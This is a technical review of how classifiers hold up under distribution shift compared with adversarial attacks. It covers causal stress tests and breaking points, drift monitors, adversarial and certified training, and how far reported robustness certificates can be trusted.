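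Limiting the size of a shift doesn't necessarily make it plausible. The test by Subbaswamy and colleagues looks for the worst subpopulation of a chosen size. In this hospital, 27% of healthy patients are tested and 27% of sick patients aren't. A subpopulation containing 20% of the healthy patients and 20% of the sick ones can therefore consist entirely of tested healthy patients and untested sick ones, as if the hospital followed the same absurd policy of testing only healthy patients.

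A causal graph can help evaluators choose what to shift. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) adds a node for each change of setting, with arrows to the variables it affects. In its lung-cancer example, a new screening policy brings in patients who are less ill, which changes the rate of weight loss among patients, so the graph includes an arrow from the policy to weight loss. The graph identifies which mechanism changes, but someone still has to decide how much it could change.

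### Breaking points

Another approach is to fix the lowest acceptable performance and find the smallest shift that reaches it. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) describes such measures as more intuitive than worst-case scores, because the user doesn't have to choose the size of the shift in advance. *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (Blanchet, Cui and colleagues, 2024) defines a model's stability as the smallest perturbation of the data that causes a chosen deterioration in performance. Lafrance and colleagues apply the idea to a single causal mechanism and call the result its breaking point.

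The data come from a mental health survey of technology workers, about half of whom have sought treatment. A classifier built from decision trees uses 22 answers to predict whether a respondent is among them. Its strongest predictor by far is the respondent's answer about how often their mental health interferes with their work.

To simulate changes, Lafrance and colleagues first built a model that generates artificial survey responses. They used the PC algorithm, which infers a causal graph from patterns of statistical independence, and added their own constraints, such as that nothing in the survey causes a person's age. They then fitted an equation for each variable based on its direct causes. The classifier performed almost identically on real and simulated respondents. Its precision, the share of its positive predictions that are correct, was 0.796 on both.

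In Lafrance and colleagues' "Self Help" scenario, people still say that their mental health interferes with their work but are less likely to seek professional treatment. They modelled this by shrinking the coefficient that links interference to treatment, in 20 steps, to half its original value. They set the lowest acceptable precision at 0.7, 40% better than random guessing.

Precision starts at 0.78 and falls below 0.7 when the link is about 35% weaker. The decline is uneven, as the second column of the next table shows. The other two columns come from a comparison with random noise, explained below.

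| Link weakened by | Precision | Answers shuffled | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.783 | 0% | 0.783 |
| 10% | 0.801 | 20% | 0.734 |
| 15% | 0.683 | 30% | 0.704 |
| 25% | 0.707 | 50% | 0.701 |
| 35% | 0.717 | 70% | 0.650 |
| 50% | 0.688 | 100% | 0.545 |

Precision is below the threshold at 15% and above it again at 35%. Each step has 500 simulated respondents, and the classifier predicts treatment for roughly 270 of them, so chance alone typically moves precision by about 0.03. The 35% breaking point comes from a rolling average that smooths out this variation. When Lafrance and colleagues looked for three consecutive steps below 0.7 and repeated the simulation 50 times, the average breaking point was 33%, with a 95% interval from 21% to 44%. They describe the result as an order-of-magnitude estimate. The interval reflects only the randomness of the simulated respondents, not uncertainty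 about the graph, the fitted coefficients or who answered the survey.

A breaking point also applies only to the change the user chose to test. Lafrance and colleagues separately weakened the links from the four next most important features. Precision never fell below the threshold for three steps in a row, even with a link at half strength. They did not search for combinations of changes, so several smaller changes together could still break the classifier.

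Lafrance and colleagues also ranked the five features with SHAP, a common method for scoring how much each feature contributes to a model's predictions. Work interference, the only feature with a breaking point, had the highest SHAP score, six times that of the next feature. Lafrance and colleagues argue that the simulation reveals a distinction SHAP cannot, but both methods single out the same feature. The simulation adds an estimate of how much change the classifier can tolerate.

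### What monitoring would have missed

Many organisations monitor a deployed model by checking whether its inputs still look like the training data. Lafrance and colleagues tested three such monitors, and none was reliable. One that measured the difference between old and new distributions raised alerts at 14 of the 21 stages. The first alert came when the link was only 5% weaker and precision was still 0.78, and later alerts did not track the decline in performance. Another, based on how well a compressed version of the data could reproduce the original, never raised an alert.

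This result follows from the design of the scenario. In the causal graph, treatment does not affect any other variable, so weakening its link to work interference leaves the input distribution unchanged, as reducing the cushioning did in the insurance example. No monitor that tracks only inputs can detect such a shift.

A monitor that uses the true outcomes can detect the shift, but only once those outcomes arrive. With immediate labels, a check for a drop in precision of more than 0.05 first raised an alert when the link was 15% weaker. With labels a week late, the first alert came when the link was 25% weaker, and with labels a month late, there was no alert before the simulation ended. These results depend on the assumed speed of change, and the whole simulated shift took only about five weeks. If people's habits changed over several years, a month's delay would matter much less.

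### Comparison with random noise

Lafrance and colleagues also compared the weakened link with a cruder test, in which they shuffled the work-interference answers among a growing share of respondents and left their other answers unchanged. Precision was 0.545 when every work-interference answer was shuffled, against 0.688 at the largest causal change. They attribute the difference to the number of relationships affected, since shuffling destroys the feature's relationships with all the other variables and the causal change affects only one.

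However, the two severity scales are not equivalent. A full shuffle removes all the information in the feature, but the largest causal change leaves the link at half its strength. At 50% on both scales, the gap nearly disappears, with a precision of 0.701 for the shuffle and 0.688 for the weakened link. That pairing is arbitrary too, because shuffling half the answers and halving a coefficient are different kinds of change. Removing the causal link completely would be a more natural counterpart to the full shuffle, but the simulation did not test this.

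Shuffling alters the inputs and keeps the labels, which suits a developer worried about data-entry errors, though it can create combinations of answers that no real respondent would give. The causal change keeps the inputs realistic and alters how they relate to the label, so it is more useful to a developer worried about changing habits. The shuffling is random, and neither test searches for the most damaging alteration, so neither is adversarial.

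### How far the simulator can be trusted

A failure in a simulated population is weaker evidence than a successful attack on an image, because it shows only that the classifier would fail if the simulator were right.

Lafrance and colleagues checked how much their result depended on the causal graph by fitting three alternatives. Two used looser statistical thresholds and fewer constraints, and gave breaking points of about 35% and 30%. The third, which included a deliberately implausible arrow from seeking treatment to the employer's health benefits, gave 40%. All three lie within the 21% to 44% interval. But the same algorithm produced all the graphs from the same survey, so they could share mistakes.

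Lafrance and colleagues used the PC algorithm to recover the exact graph from a small synthetic dataset, but the algorithm makes many mistakes on other data. Komnick, Lammers and colleagues (2025) tested it on two larger graphs in *Causal Explanation of Concept Drift*. On one with 13 features and nearly 50,000 samples, it found 19 of 38 arrows correctly. On the other, with 31 features and 5,000 samples, it found 8 of 26 and reversed another 16. In *FoundCause* (2026), the algorithm averaged 0.449 over 14 benchmark datasets, on a scale where 1 means that it found every arrow, with the right direction and no extras. Komnick and colleagues could usually identify which feature's mechanism had changed even from a poor graph, but they had data from before and after the change. A stress test carried out in advance has only the data from before.

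The algorithm also assumes that the survey measures every common cause of its variables, which is doubtful here. The question about work interference begins "If you have a mental health condition", and Lafrance and colleagues treat a blank as a separate answer. People without a condition had good reason to leave it blank and little reason to seek treatment, but no other question records whether someone has a condition. This missing variable may therefore explain much of the link between interference and treatment. If it does, weakening the link does not correspond to any single change in how people behave.

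The form of the equations also matters. Each one adds up the separate contributions of a variable's causes before turning the total into a category, so it cannot represent a case where, say, family history matters only for people whose work suffers. Lafrance and colleagues acknowledge that the method is limited where relationships are not linear.

Even with the right equations, changing a coefficient may not produce the intended scenario. If people whose work suffers stopped seeking help and nobody else changed, the overall share seeking treatment should fall clearly. The reported results imply that it fell only from about 53% at the first step to 50% at the last, while the share of all respondents who had sought treatment but were missed by the classifier rose from about 9% to 13%. Shrinking the coefficient apparently made people with frequent interference less likely to seek treatment,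 but also made people with little interference more likely to, which is not part of the Self Help scenario. Comparing the simulated treatment rates for each level of interference with the intended scenario would reveal such a mismatch before anyone relied on the breaking point.

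## Whether training for one kind of robustness brings the other

In the two-feature example, the classifiers with the best certified accuracy failed completely when the spurious correlation reversed. Trained networks are rarely the best possible classifiers, so only experiments can show how much this conflict matters in practice. Most experiments concern adversarial training, in which the developer attacks each training example and trains the model on the altered version. There is less evidence on certified training, which makes a model's robustness easier to prove.

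Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) found, in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, that training a network to resist adversarial attacks often makes it rely more on spurious features. There was some reason to expect the two kinds of robustness to improve together, because several papers they cite, including *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks*, attribute adversarial vulnerability to spurious features. If that were the whole explanation, a network trained to resist attacks should rely on such features less.

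### Why attacks make spurious features useful

They began with a linear model. The target Y is a weighted sum of core features plus noise. The spurious features are correlated with the core features but add no information once the core features are known. The model predicts Y from a weighted sum of all the features, and an attacker may move the features by up to ε. For normally distributed data, the average squared error under the worst attack is

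> 0.36σ² + (0.80σ + ε‖θ‖)²,

where σ is the typical size of the error without an attack and ‖θ‖ is the size of the model's weights. When ε = 0, this is just σ², and the best model gives the spurious features no weight. As ε grows, it pays to accept a larger σ in return for smaller weights.

The norm to use for ‖θ‖ depends on the attack. An ℓ1 attacker can change the features by a total of at most ε and does the most damage by changing only the feature whose weight has the largest absolute value, so ‖θ‖ is that absolute value. For an ℓ2 attacker, ‖θ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. An ℓ∞ attacker can change every feature by ε at once, so ‖θ‖ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

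Suppose a core feature predicts Y with a weight of 1, and a spurious feature is nearly a copy of the core feature. The model can use the core feature alone or give each feature a weight of 0.5. The table shows how far an attack with ε = 1 can move the prediction.

| Features used | Weights | ℓ1 attack | ℓ2 attack | ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core only | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both, same scale | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1 |
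| Both, spurious feature three times as large | 0.5 and 0.17 | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.67 |

Using both features helps against ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks because these limit the total change across the features. It doesn't help against an ℓ∞ attack when the features have the same scale, since the attacker can move each one by the full ε. It does help if the spurious feature has a larger scale, because that feature then needs only a small weight to contribute half of the prediction, and moving it by ε changes the prediction less. In the two-feature example, S was six times as large as C, so using both features helped in this way.

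Moayeri and colleagues confirmed the pattern numerically with two core and three spurious features. Under ℓ1 and ℓ2 training, the spurious features' share of the squared weights rose with ε. Under ℓ∞ training, the share rose with ε only after they scaled up the spurious features. They then disturbed the relationship between the spurious and core features with random noise. This shift consistently degraded a model trained adversarially on all the features more than one trained adversarially on the core features alone.

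### Twenty image models

The image experiments used 20 ResNets, a standard type of image network, adversarially trained on ImageNet. They covered two network sizes and two types of attack, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, with five values of ε for each combination.

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary images, so Moayeri and colleagues divided each network's accuracy on shifted images by its accuracy on ordinary ones. On ImageNet-C, which adds corruptions such as noise and blur, this ratio was about the same for every network. On ObjectNet, which consists of photographs of household objects taken in people's homes, the ratio was lower for adversarially trained networks than for normally trained ones. Moayeri and colleagues attribute this difference to the fact that blur degrades the object and background alike, while ObjectNet breaks the usual link between them. But ObjectNet also changes viewpoints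 and rotations, so this comparison alone can't show that backgrounds caused the lower ratio.

Two datasets that paste objects onto new backgrounds give more direct evidence. In ImageNet-9, the new background comes from either another image of the same class or a random image. Switching from same-class to random backgrounds reduced accuracy more in nine of the ten ℓ2-trained networks, and in five of the ten ℓ∞-trained networks, than in the ordinary networks. The larger ResNet trained with ℓ2 attacks at ε = 5 lost 18.9% of its accuracy, while its ordinary counterpart lost 9.7%.

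The Waterbirds dataset contains images of land birds and waterbirds against land or water backgrounds, and the background matches the bird in 95% of the training images. Moayeri and colleagues trained only a new final layer for each network on these images. All ten ℓ2-trained networks and six of the ten ℓ∞-trained ones had a larger gap in accuracy between matching and mismatching backgrounds than the ordinary network of the same size. In both datasets, the gaps also grew almost steadily with ε, which is good evidence that the adversarial training itself increased the reliance on backgrounds.

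Another test added noise to either the object or its surroundings and compared the effects. As ε rose, the ℓ2-trained networks became less sensitive to the object relative to the background. For ℓ∞ training, this happened on a dataset with ten broad classes but not on one with a thousand narrow classes. Moayeri and colleagues conjecture that backgrounds differ less among a thousand classes, so a smaller perturbation can make one resemble another. In the linear model, this would mean that the spurious features have a smaller scale. The explanation is plausible, but they did not measure the scale of backgrounds directly.

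They also tested whether a spurious feature can make a network harder to attack. They gave CIFAR-10 images a slight tint, mostly red for five of the classes and mostly green for the other five, and trained networks on them with standard training. A stronger link between tint and class gave higher accuracy under attack, provided the test images kept the link. The advantage under attack was up to four times the advantage on unattacked images. An evaluator who looked only at attack results would have picked the network that had learned from the strongest spurious correlation.

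### When ℓ∞ perturbations help

The linear model suggests that ℓ∞ training is harmless unless the spurious features have the larger scale. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) found in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* that ℓ∞ training can even reduce reliance on spurious features.

Adversarial training is hard to analyse because the attacks change as the model learns, so one analysis splits it into two stages. The first stage fits a linear classifier to clean data and uses it to push every training example a small step towards the wrong class. The second stage fits a new classifier to the altered examples. The analysis then tests this second classifier on clean data in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the label.

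The label in their model is +1 or −1. The core feature varies randomly around μ₁ for positive cases and −μ₁ for negative ones. The spurious feature varies around μ₂ or −μ₂, and the sign of this centre matches the label with probability ζ. They use separability to measure how easily a classifier can use each feature. For a feature that is a single number, separability is μ² divided by the variance. Separability differs from scale. Measuring a length in millimetres instead of metres multiplies its scale by a thousand but leaves its separability unchanged, because the random variation grows by the same factor.

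When the spurious correlation was moderate, training with ℓ∞ perturbations improved accuracy after the shift for a wide range of separabilities. When the correlation was strong, this training helped only if the core feature was more separable than the spurious one, and if the spurious feature was more separable, both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations reduced accuracy. Training with ℓ2 perturbations did not consistently improve accuracy in any setting.

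A simplified calculation shows why the strength of the correlation matters. It assumes that both features have a variance of 1 around their centres and that both classifiers are fitted by least squares. Among positive cases, the core feature averages μ₁ and the spurious feature averages (2ζ − 1)μ₂, because the mismatched cases cancel some of the matched ones. An ℓ∞ attack subtracts the same ε from both averages. The smaller average therefore loses a larger fraction of its value, and the second classifier reduces that feature's weight by the same fraction.

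With ζ = 0.75 and both centres at 2, the averages are 2 for the core feature and 1 for the spurious one. Subtracting 0.1 removes 5% of the core average and 10% of the spurious average, so the second classifier relies relatively more on the core feature. With ζ = 0.95, μ₁ = 1 and μ₂ = 2, the core average is 1 and the spurious average is 1.8. Subtracting 0.1 then removes 10% of the core average and about 6% of the spurious average, so the attack increases the reliance on the spurious feature.

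An ℓ2 attack moves each feature in proportion to its weight in the first classifier. Relative to its average, the spurious feature gets a lower weight from least squares than the core feature does, because the mismatches make the spurious feature more variable. The attack therefore always removes a larger fraction of the core feature's average, and reliance on the spurious feature rises.

Wang, Pan and Wang thus leave the result for ℓ2 training unchanged but make the one for ℓ∞ training conditional on correlation strength and separability. This might explain why about half of the ℓ∞-trained image networks relied on backgrounds more than ordinary networks did, while the rest did not. Checking that would require measuring how separable backgrounds are in real photographs, which Wang, Pan and Wang consider difficult.

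The experiments used linear classifiers and synthetic data with two features. On this data, standard adversarial training, which generates new attacks at every step, gave the same pattern as the two-stage version. The theoretical results use ε = 0.01 with centres between 0.5 and 3, so they indicate the direction of a small effect. They don't cover attacks strong enough to erase the core feature, like the one in the two-feature example, where an attacker could move C by twice its size.

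### Training for interventions

A developer can instead train a model to withstand interventions. Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift*, consider a system that predicts two variables, A and B, where A causes B. In one example, the system checks chest X-rays for pneumonia and for fluid around the lungs. Pneumonia can cause the fluid, so the part of the network meant to detect pneumonia may learn to detect fluid instead, and then fail on patients whose fluid has another cause.

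An intervention that sets B independently of A removes the correlation. Sreekumar and Boddeti assume that the training data include some examples collected under such interventions. Their method, RepLIn, computes separate internal representations for A and B. On the interventional examples, it penalizes statistical dependence between the two representations, because A and B are independent there. It also trains each representation to contain information about its own variable, since otherwise the network could avoid the penalty by learning nothing useful.

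They tested this on synthetic points arranged like the blades of a windmill. A determines the blade and B determines the distance from the centre, and B equals A unless someone intervenes. With 40,000 training examples, 1% of them interventional, an ordinary network predicted A with 99.97% accuracy on observational data and 58.56% after an intervention on B. The next table shows accuracy after interventions in their main comparison, where RepLIn and the second baseline both sampled interventional examples more often.

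| Interventional share of training data | Ordinary training | Ordinary training with resampling | Best of six other methods | RepLIn with resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76.87% | 73.70% | 80.10% | 88.46% |
| 10% | 62.78% | 73.62% | 80.35% | 87.91% |
| 1% | 60.15% | 70.20% | 73.92% | 78.41% |

Another experiment with RepLIn sampled images from CelebA so that smiling determined gender in most of the training data, and then broke the link. The relative loss of accuracy was 4 to 7 percentage points smaller with RepLIn than with resampling alone. RepLIn also lost less accuracy than resampling in a test on toxic online comments.

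RepLIn needs plenty of interventional data when the causal graph is larger. In a five-variable test with half of the training data from interventions, it predicted one of the root causes with 95.37% accuracy after an intervention on one of that cause's effects, compared with 79.71% for resampling. When 10% of the data came from interventions, resampling was slightly better, at 73.97% compared with 72.15%. RepLIn also requires the user to know which variable each intervention changed and that variable's direct causes.

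The main experiments measure accuracy after interventions but not under attack, so they don't show whether RepLIn makes a network more robust to attack. Both kinds of robustness are easier to work out in a study of regression. *Robust Optimization in Causal Models and G-Causal Normalizing Flows* (Visentin and Cheridito, 2025) compares a causal regressor, which predicts a variable only from its direct causes, with one that uses all the other variables.

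Suppose a model estimates the concentration of a drug in the blood from the dose and a urine test. In suitable units, the concentration equals the dose plus noise, and the test result equals the concentration plus noise. Each noise term has a variance of 1. The causal regressor uses only the dose and has a mean squared error of 1. The best predictor from both inputs is their average, which has a mean squared error of 0.5.

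If a new laboratory's tests read too high by s, the causal regressor is unaffected, but the other predictor's error becomes 0.5 + s²/4. The other predictor is still better at s = 1, where its error is 0.75, but it is worse once s exceeds about 1.4. At s = 3, its error is 2.75.

Visentin and Cheridito found the same pattern in their experiments. They generated random linear models with ten variables, two of which were targets, and replaced the mechanism of one non-target variable at a time. Under small interventions, the non-causal regressor did better than the causal one because it could use the targets' effects to predict the targets. As the interventions grew, its worst-case error rose quickly while the causal regressor's stayed stable. The non-causal regressor's performance worsened first in the least favourable cases. Visentin and Cheridito accept that non-causal predictors can be close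 to optimal when shifts are mild.

They also prove that the best causal predictor has the lowest possible worst-case loss over all interventions that leave the target's mechanism unchanged. They start with any such intervention and add another that makes every variable other than the target's direct causes independent of the target. Those variables then can't help predict the target, so no predictor has a lower loss than the causal one. Since the added intervention doesn't change the causal predictor's loss, every other predictor's worst-case loss is at least as high.

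The theorem requires the direct causes to stay within the range of values seen in the original population. If another hospital gives much larger doses, the original data can't show how blood concentration responds to them.

In the drug example, the causal regressor has weights of 1 and 0, and the non-causal one has weights of 0.5 and 0.5. Under an ℓ2 attack, the typical error and the size of the weights are both 1 for the causal regressor and 0.71 for the non-causal one. The causal regressor's squared error is therefore exactly twice as large at every ε, by the formula for attacks on linear models. It is more vulnerable to small attacks on the inputs, even though it is safe against any change in the urine test.

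### Certified defences described as causal

Some certified defences use causal language to describe a guarantee about individual inputs. In *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022) study classifiers that judge whether a review is positive. They argue that an author's style affects both the text and the label. Professional film critics, for instance, may use more jargon and give harsher reviews. A classifier can learn that jargon signals a negative review, and an attacker can then fool it by adding jargon to a positive one.

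The remedy starts from the causal effect of the text on the label. Suppose reviews with a certain wording are positive 40% of the time when professionals write them and 70% of the time when amateurs do. Suppose also that professionals write 80% of the reviews with this wording but only 20% of all reviews. Then 46% of the reviews with this wording are positive, but weighting by each group's share of all reviews gives 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 70% = 64%. The second calculation, called backdoor adjustment, corresponds to an intervention that sets the wording regardless of who writes the review.

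Zhao and colleagues point out that randomized smoothing has the same mathematical form, but averages over noise instead of styles. Their method, CISS, converts a review into a vector and applies smoothing to it. Interval bounds give an upper limit on how far any allowed combination of word substitutions can move the vector, and the smoothing theorem gives a safe distance within which the vote's outcome cannot change. The prediction is certified if the safe distance is at least as large as the upper limit. For example, with σ = 1 and a winning share of at least 0.95, the safe distance is 1.64, which is enough if substitutions can move the vector by at most 1.2.

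The certificate therefore covers one review at a time, under any number of substitutions from a fixed list of similar words. Zhao and colleagues certified 90.58% of reviews on the YELP dataset and 76.45% on IMDB, where the best earlier methods reached 83.81% and 69.20%. Accuracy under a strong substitution attack was only slightly higher than the certified figures, at 91.72% on YELP and 78.29% on IMDB. In a separate test, accuracy on YELP stayed above 80% under attacks that reworded whole sentences, which the certificate does not cover.

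The proof doesn't use the causal graph. CISS assumes Gaussian noise and doesn't estimate how writing styles are distributed among reviewers. The certified distance would be valid for any classifier placed after the encoder, even if style had no effect on the label. The certificate also doesn't bound accuracy in a population where professional critics become more generous. That change would alter how style correlates with the label across reviews, and it could do so without changing the text of any existing review.

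Qiao, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Causal Defense with Generalizable Robustness*, test their certificates on a shifted population. Their training data come from several domains, or sources, in which the same core features determine the label but the spurious correlations differ. One dataset contains coloured handwritten digits to be classified as low or high, and the link between colour and label reverses in the test domain.

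The GLEAN method trains an encoder with invariant risk minimization, which penalises a representation if the classifier built on it could do better in one training domain by adjusting to that domain. A representation of colour is penalised because the relation between colour and label differs between domains, while a digit's shape relates to the label in the same way throughout. The method assumes that the training domains differ by interventions, so nobody has to carry them out.

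For the certificate, GLEAN adds noise to the representation and calculates a smoothing radius there. The encoder has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the radius also holds for the image. With a constant of 2, a radius of 0.3 in the representation would give only 0.15 for the image. (One theorem in the paper describes the noise as added to the image, but the argument needs noise in the representation, which is what the procedure uses.)

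The table gives certified accuracy in the test domain at two ℓ2 radii. The competing methods all use smoothing without the causal training.

| Test set | GLEAN, radius 0 | GLEAN, radius 0.25 | Best competitor, radius 0 | Best competitor, radius 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 64.3% | 53.2% | 27.2% | 10.5% |
| CelebA | 62.0% | 51.0% | 31.0% | 26.0% |
| DomainNet | 63.0% | 43.0% | 33.0% | 28.0% |

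The competitors do worse than guessing on the digits, presumably because they rely on colour. Much of GLEAN's advantage comes from getting more predictions right. On CelebA, 82% of its correct predictions still have a certificate at radius 0.25, against 84% for the best competitor. On DomainNet at radius 0.45, two competitors overtake it, with 27% against 23%. The improvement seems to come from the causal training, because certified accuracy on the digits fell when Qiao and colleagues removed the invariance penalty.

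The paper presents its theory as a guarantee across domains, but the theory guarantees only that two inputs with the same learned representation get the same prediction. Any classifier that uses only that representation has this property. The theory doesn't prove that the encoder will give matching objects matching representations in a new domain, or limit how many inputs the encoder will get wrong. Each radius in the table certifies the prediction for one image. The share of images that are both correctly classified and certified was measured on one labelled test domain, and would have to be measured again for a different domain.

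A certificate can also follow realistic variation more closely without covering a change in the population. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) shapes the smoothing noise to match how the data vary near an input. Rescaling the space makes this noise equal in all directions, so the usual smoothing theorem applies. Reversing the rescaling then stretches the certified ball. At high noise levels, the method certifies far more inputs than ordinary smoothing does, but each certificate still covers only changes within a certain distance of a single input or its representation.

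The same holds for the "real-world distribution shifts" benchmark, which *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) defines by a ball in a generative model's internal space. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* applies this kind of verification to ordinarily trained classifiers. With a 20-minute limit per image, the verifier certified 76 of 100 correctly classified images against slight shearing, but only 4 when the allowed range of shearing doubled.

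### Certified training under distribution shift

Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, compared networks from certified, adversarial and ordinary training on shifted data. The certified methods all build on interval bounds. Mao et al. trained networks on MNIST for ℓ∞ radii of 0.1 and 0.3, then tested them on MNIST-C, which applies 15 corruptions, such as stripes and brightness changes, that none of the networks had seen in training. To allow for differences in ordinary accuracy, they divided each network's accuracy on corrupted digits by its accuracy on clean ones.

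Certified training did better than ordinary training on many corruptions, but its effect depended heavily on the type. It helped a lot on images reduced to their edges, while adversarial training did better on stripes, and both failed on brightness. Where certified training did badly, adversarial training usually did no better than ordinary training either. Mao and colleagues suspect that those corruptions conflict with adversarial robustness itself. Tests on corrupted CIFAR-10 images gave consistent results.

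Mao and colleagues found no strong correlation between the networks' rankings by certified accuracy and their rankings on corrupted images. Certified accuracy itself may not carry over from one test set to another. According to *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026), on MNIST, networks that did unusually well on one test set also tended to do well on a second, but this tendency was weak for images of frost on Mars.

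Corruptions are a limited test of the conflict between the two criteria because they leave most spurious correlations in place. This is also true of ImageNet-C, where adversarially trained networks showed no extra loss. The better test is to break a correlation, as in the GLEAN experiments, where smoothed classifiers did very badly. But those experiments include no ordinarily trained network without smoothing, so it is unclear from them whether training for certificates increased reliance on spurious features or merely failed to reduce it. One of the competing methods adds adversarial training to smoothing. At radius 0, it was more accurate than plain smoothing on the coloured digits (27.2% against 18.1%) and less accurate on CelebA (25% against 31%).

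Retraining on data from the new population can leave a certified system answering fewer requests, even when fresh labels are available. *Available Guardrails*, which studies systems that may decline to answer, also tests what happens when the correct outcomes change while the inputs look the same. Reweighting by input can't correct for this. After a 5% shift, recalibrating on fresh labels restored precision to 0.913, but the system answered only about half as many requests. After a 10% shift, the recalibrated system answered no requests.

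## How far reported certificates can be trusted

Comparing certificates across the two criteria makes sense only if each figure is reliable within its own framework. A certified accuracy can depend heavily on the training seed or the choice of verifier, even when every proof behind it is valid. A bound over interventions can be valid for the causal model that produced it but wrong for the real population, because other causal models may fit the same data.

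### Random seeds

A number called the seed determines the random choices in training a network, such as its initial weights. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao trained ten small MNIST networks that differed only in their seeds. They then ran α,β-CROWN on each network with the same 100 test images and a limit of five minutes per image.

| ε (ℓ∞) | Average share of images certified | Standard deviation across seeds |
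|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |

The standard deviation of ordinary accuracy was only 0.057 points, partly because Le and Cao stopped training each network once its test accuracy reached 99.4%.

The spread also looks smaller when expressed as a radius. In this range, the average share of certified images falls by about 30 points for each 0.001 added to ε. A network whose certified radii were all 0.001 larger than average, a difference of about 14% at ε = 0.007, would therefore score about 30 points higher. Where the curve is this steep, small differences in certified radius between networks produce large differences in certified accuracy at a single ε.

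On a second dataset, photographs of the surface of Mars that may show frost, the standard deviation was between 4.9 and 6.3 points at five of the six radii and 11.8 at the other. Chance would produce a spread of about 5 points if it decided each image separately and no network were more robust overall. This may explain the weak link, mentioned earlier, between scores on different sets of Mars images. The correlation between scores on the two halves of the test images was as low as 0.31, compared with at least 0.97 on MNIST. With only ten networks, however, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8.

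This weakens claims that one training method is better than another, but it doesn't invalidate any certificate, since each proof concerns one trained network. Le and Cao surveyed 11 papers, including the one on LipNeXt. The papers' largest reported improvements ranged from 2.04 to 9.85 percentage points, and none of the papers gave confidence intervals. Even if results varied across seeds with a standard deviation of only 5 points, the difference between one run of each method would have a standard deviation of 7 points. Averaging ten runs of each would reduce it to 2.2.

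This experiment doesn't show whether the 11 papers' results vary that much. Le and Cao used ordinary training, and their networks lost most of their certificates at ε = 0.008, whereas certifiably trained MNIST networks keep theirs at 0.1 and beyond. Certifiably trained networks may vary much less. Some of the measured spread may also come from images on which the verifier timed out.

Le and Cao object that training many networks and deploying the one with the best score amounts to tuning the seed on the test set. A developer can avoid this by choosing the seed on one set of images and reporting the score on another. Judging by the correlations, the best MNIST network would probably keep most of its lead on the second set.

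### The choice of verifier

Maleki, Adibi and colleagues (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, show how much a score can depend on the verifier. They compared two networks with the same architecture, one hidden layer of 500 neurons, on MNIST at ε = 0.1. One network's training used a penalty based on linear programming, and the other's used semidefinite programming.

Linear and semidefinite programs both approximate the ReLU. If a is the input to a neuron, three conditions determine its output z: z ≥ 0, z ≥ a and z(z − a) = 0. The last condition contains a product, which makes the exact problem hard. A linear program replaces this condition with straight-line bounds. A semidefinite program treats each product as a new variable and requires the table of these variables to have no negative eigenvalues, as is true of any table of actual products. The semidefinite program usually gives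 tighter bounds but takes far longer to solve.

| Network | Certified by linear program | Certified by semidefinite program | Withstood attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with linear programming | 82% | 88% | 88% |
| Trained with semidefinite programming | 42% | 88% | 90% |

An evaluator using only the linear program would conclude that the first network was about twice as robust. The other two columns show that the true figure is 88% for the first network and between 88% and 90% for the second, so the second is at least as robust. Networks trained to suit one kind of bound often do badly under another. Small changes to a verifier can matter as much. When Maleki and colleagues removed some constraints from the semidefinite program, the share it certified on the second network fell from 88% to 42%.

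If every verifier is sound, a certificate from any one of them is enough to show that an input is robust. Maleki and colleagues therefore run the faster verifier first and use the slower one only on the inputs left unresolved. For the first network, this reduced the average time per image from 329 minutes to 59 and still certified 88%. In another example, the linear program alone certified 14% of images, the semidefinite program alone 22%, and the two together 36%. The semidefinite program should be the stronger of the two, but its solver failed to converge on some images.

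These networks are tiny, and a modern branch-and-bound verifier might resolve most of the images that the linear program could not. But on larger networks branch and bound also runs out of time, so certified accuracy still depends partly on how well the network suits the verifier. Reporting accuracy under attack alongside certified accuracy at least shows the uncertainty. A reader who saw 42% certified accuracy and 90% accuracy under attack would know that the verifier had left almost half of the images unresolved.

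### Rounding errors and software faults

A loose verifier makes a network look less robust than it is. A false certificate is more serious because it covers an input that an attacker can exploit. False certificates are hard to count because nobody knows the right answer for most test problems. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, explain that the annual verification competition uses majority voting when tools disagree because of numerical tolerances. If no tool finds a counterexample, the organisers treat the network as robust. A false certificate would therefore not count as an error if every tool missed the counterexample.

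Troxell and colleagues build networks that are robust by construction. One design uses pairs of neurons that compute ReLU(s + b) and ReLU(s + c), with b larger than c. The first output is never smaller than the second, so a class whose score is a positive constant plus this difference always scores higher than a class whose score is zero. A verifier that bounds each neuron separately does not account for this relationship. With b = 0.5, c = 0 and s between −1 and 1, the first output ranges from 0 to 1.5 and the second from 0 to 1, so the verifier's lower bound on the difference is −1, although the true minimum is 0.

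Tests on robust networks exposed several problems with numerical tolerances and a bug in popular verifiers. Because all the test networks are robust, these tests can catch a verifier that reports a nonexistent counterexample but not one that issues a false certificate.

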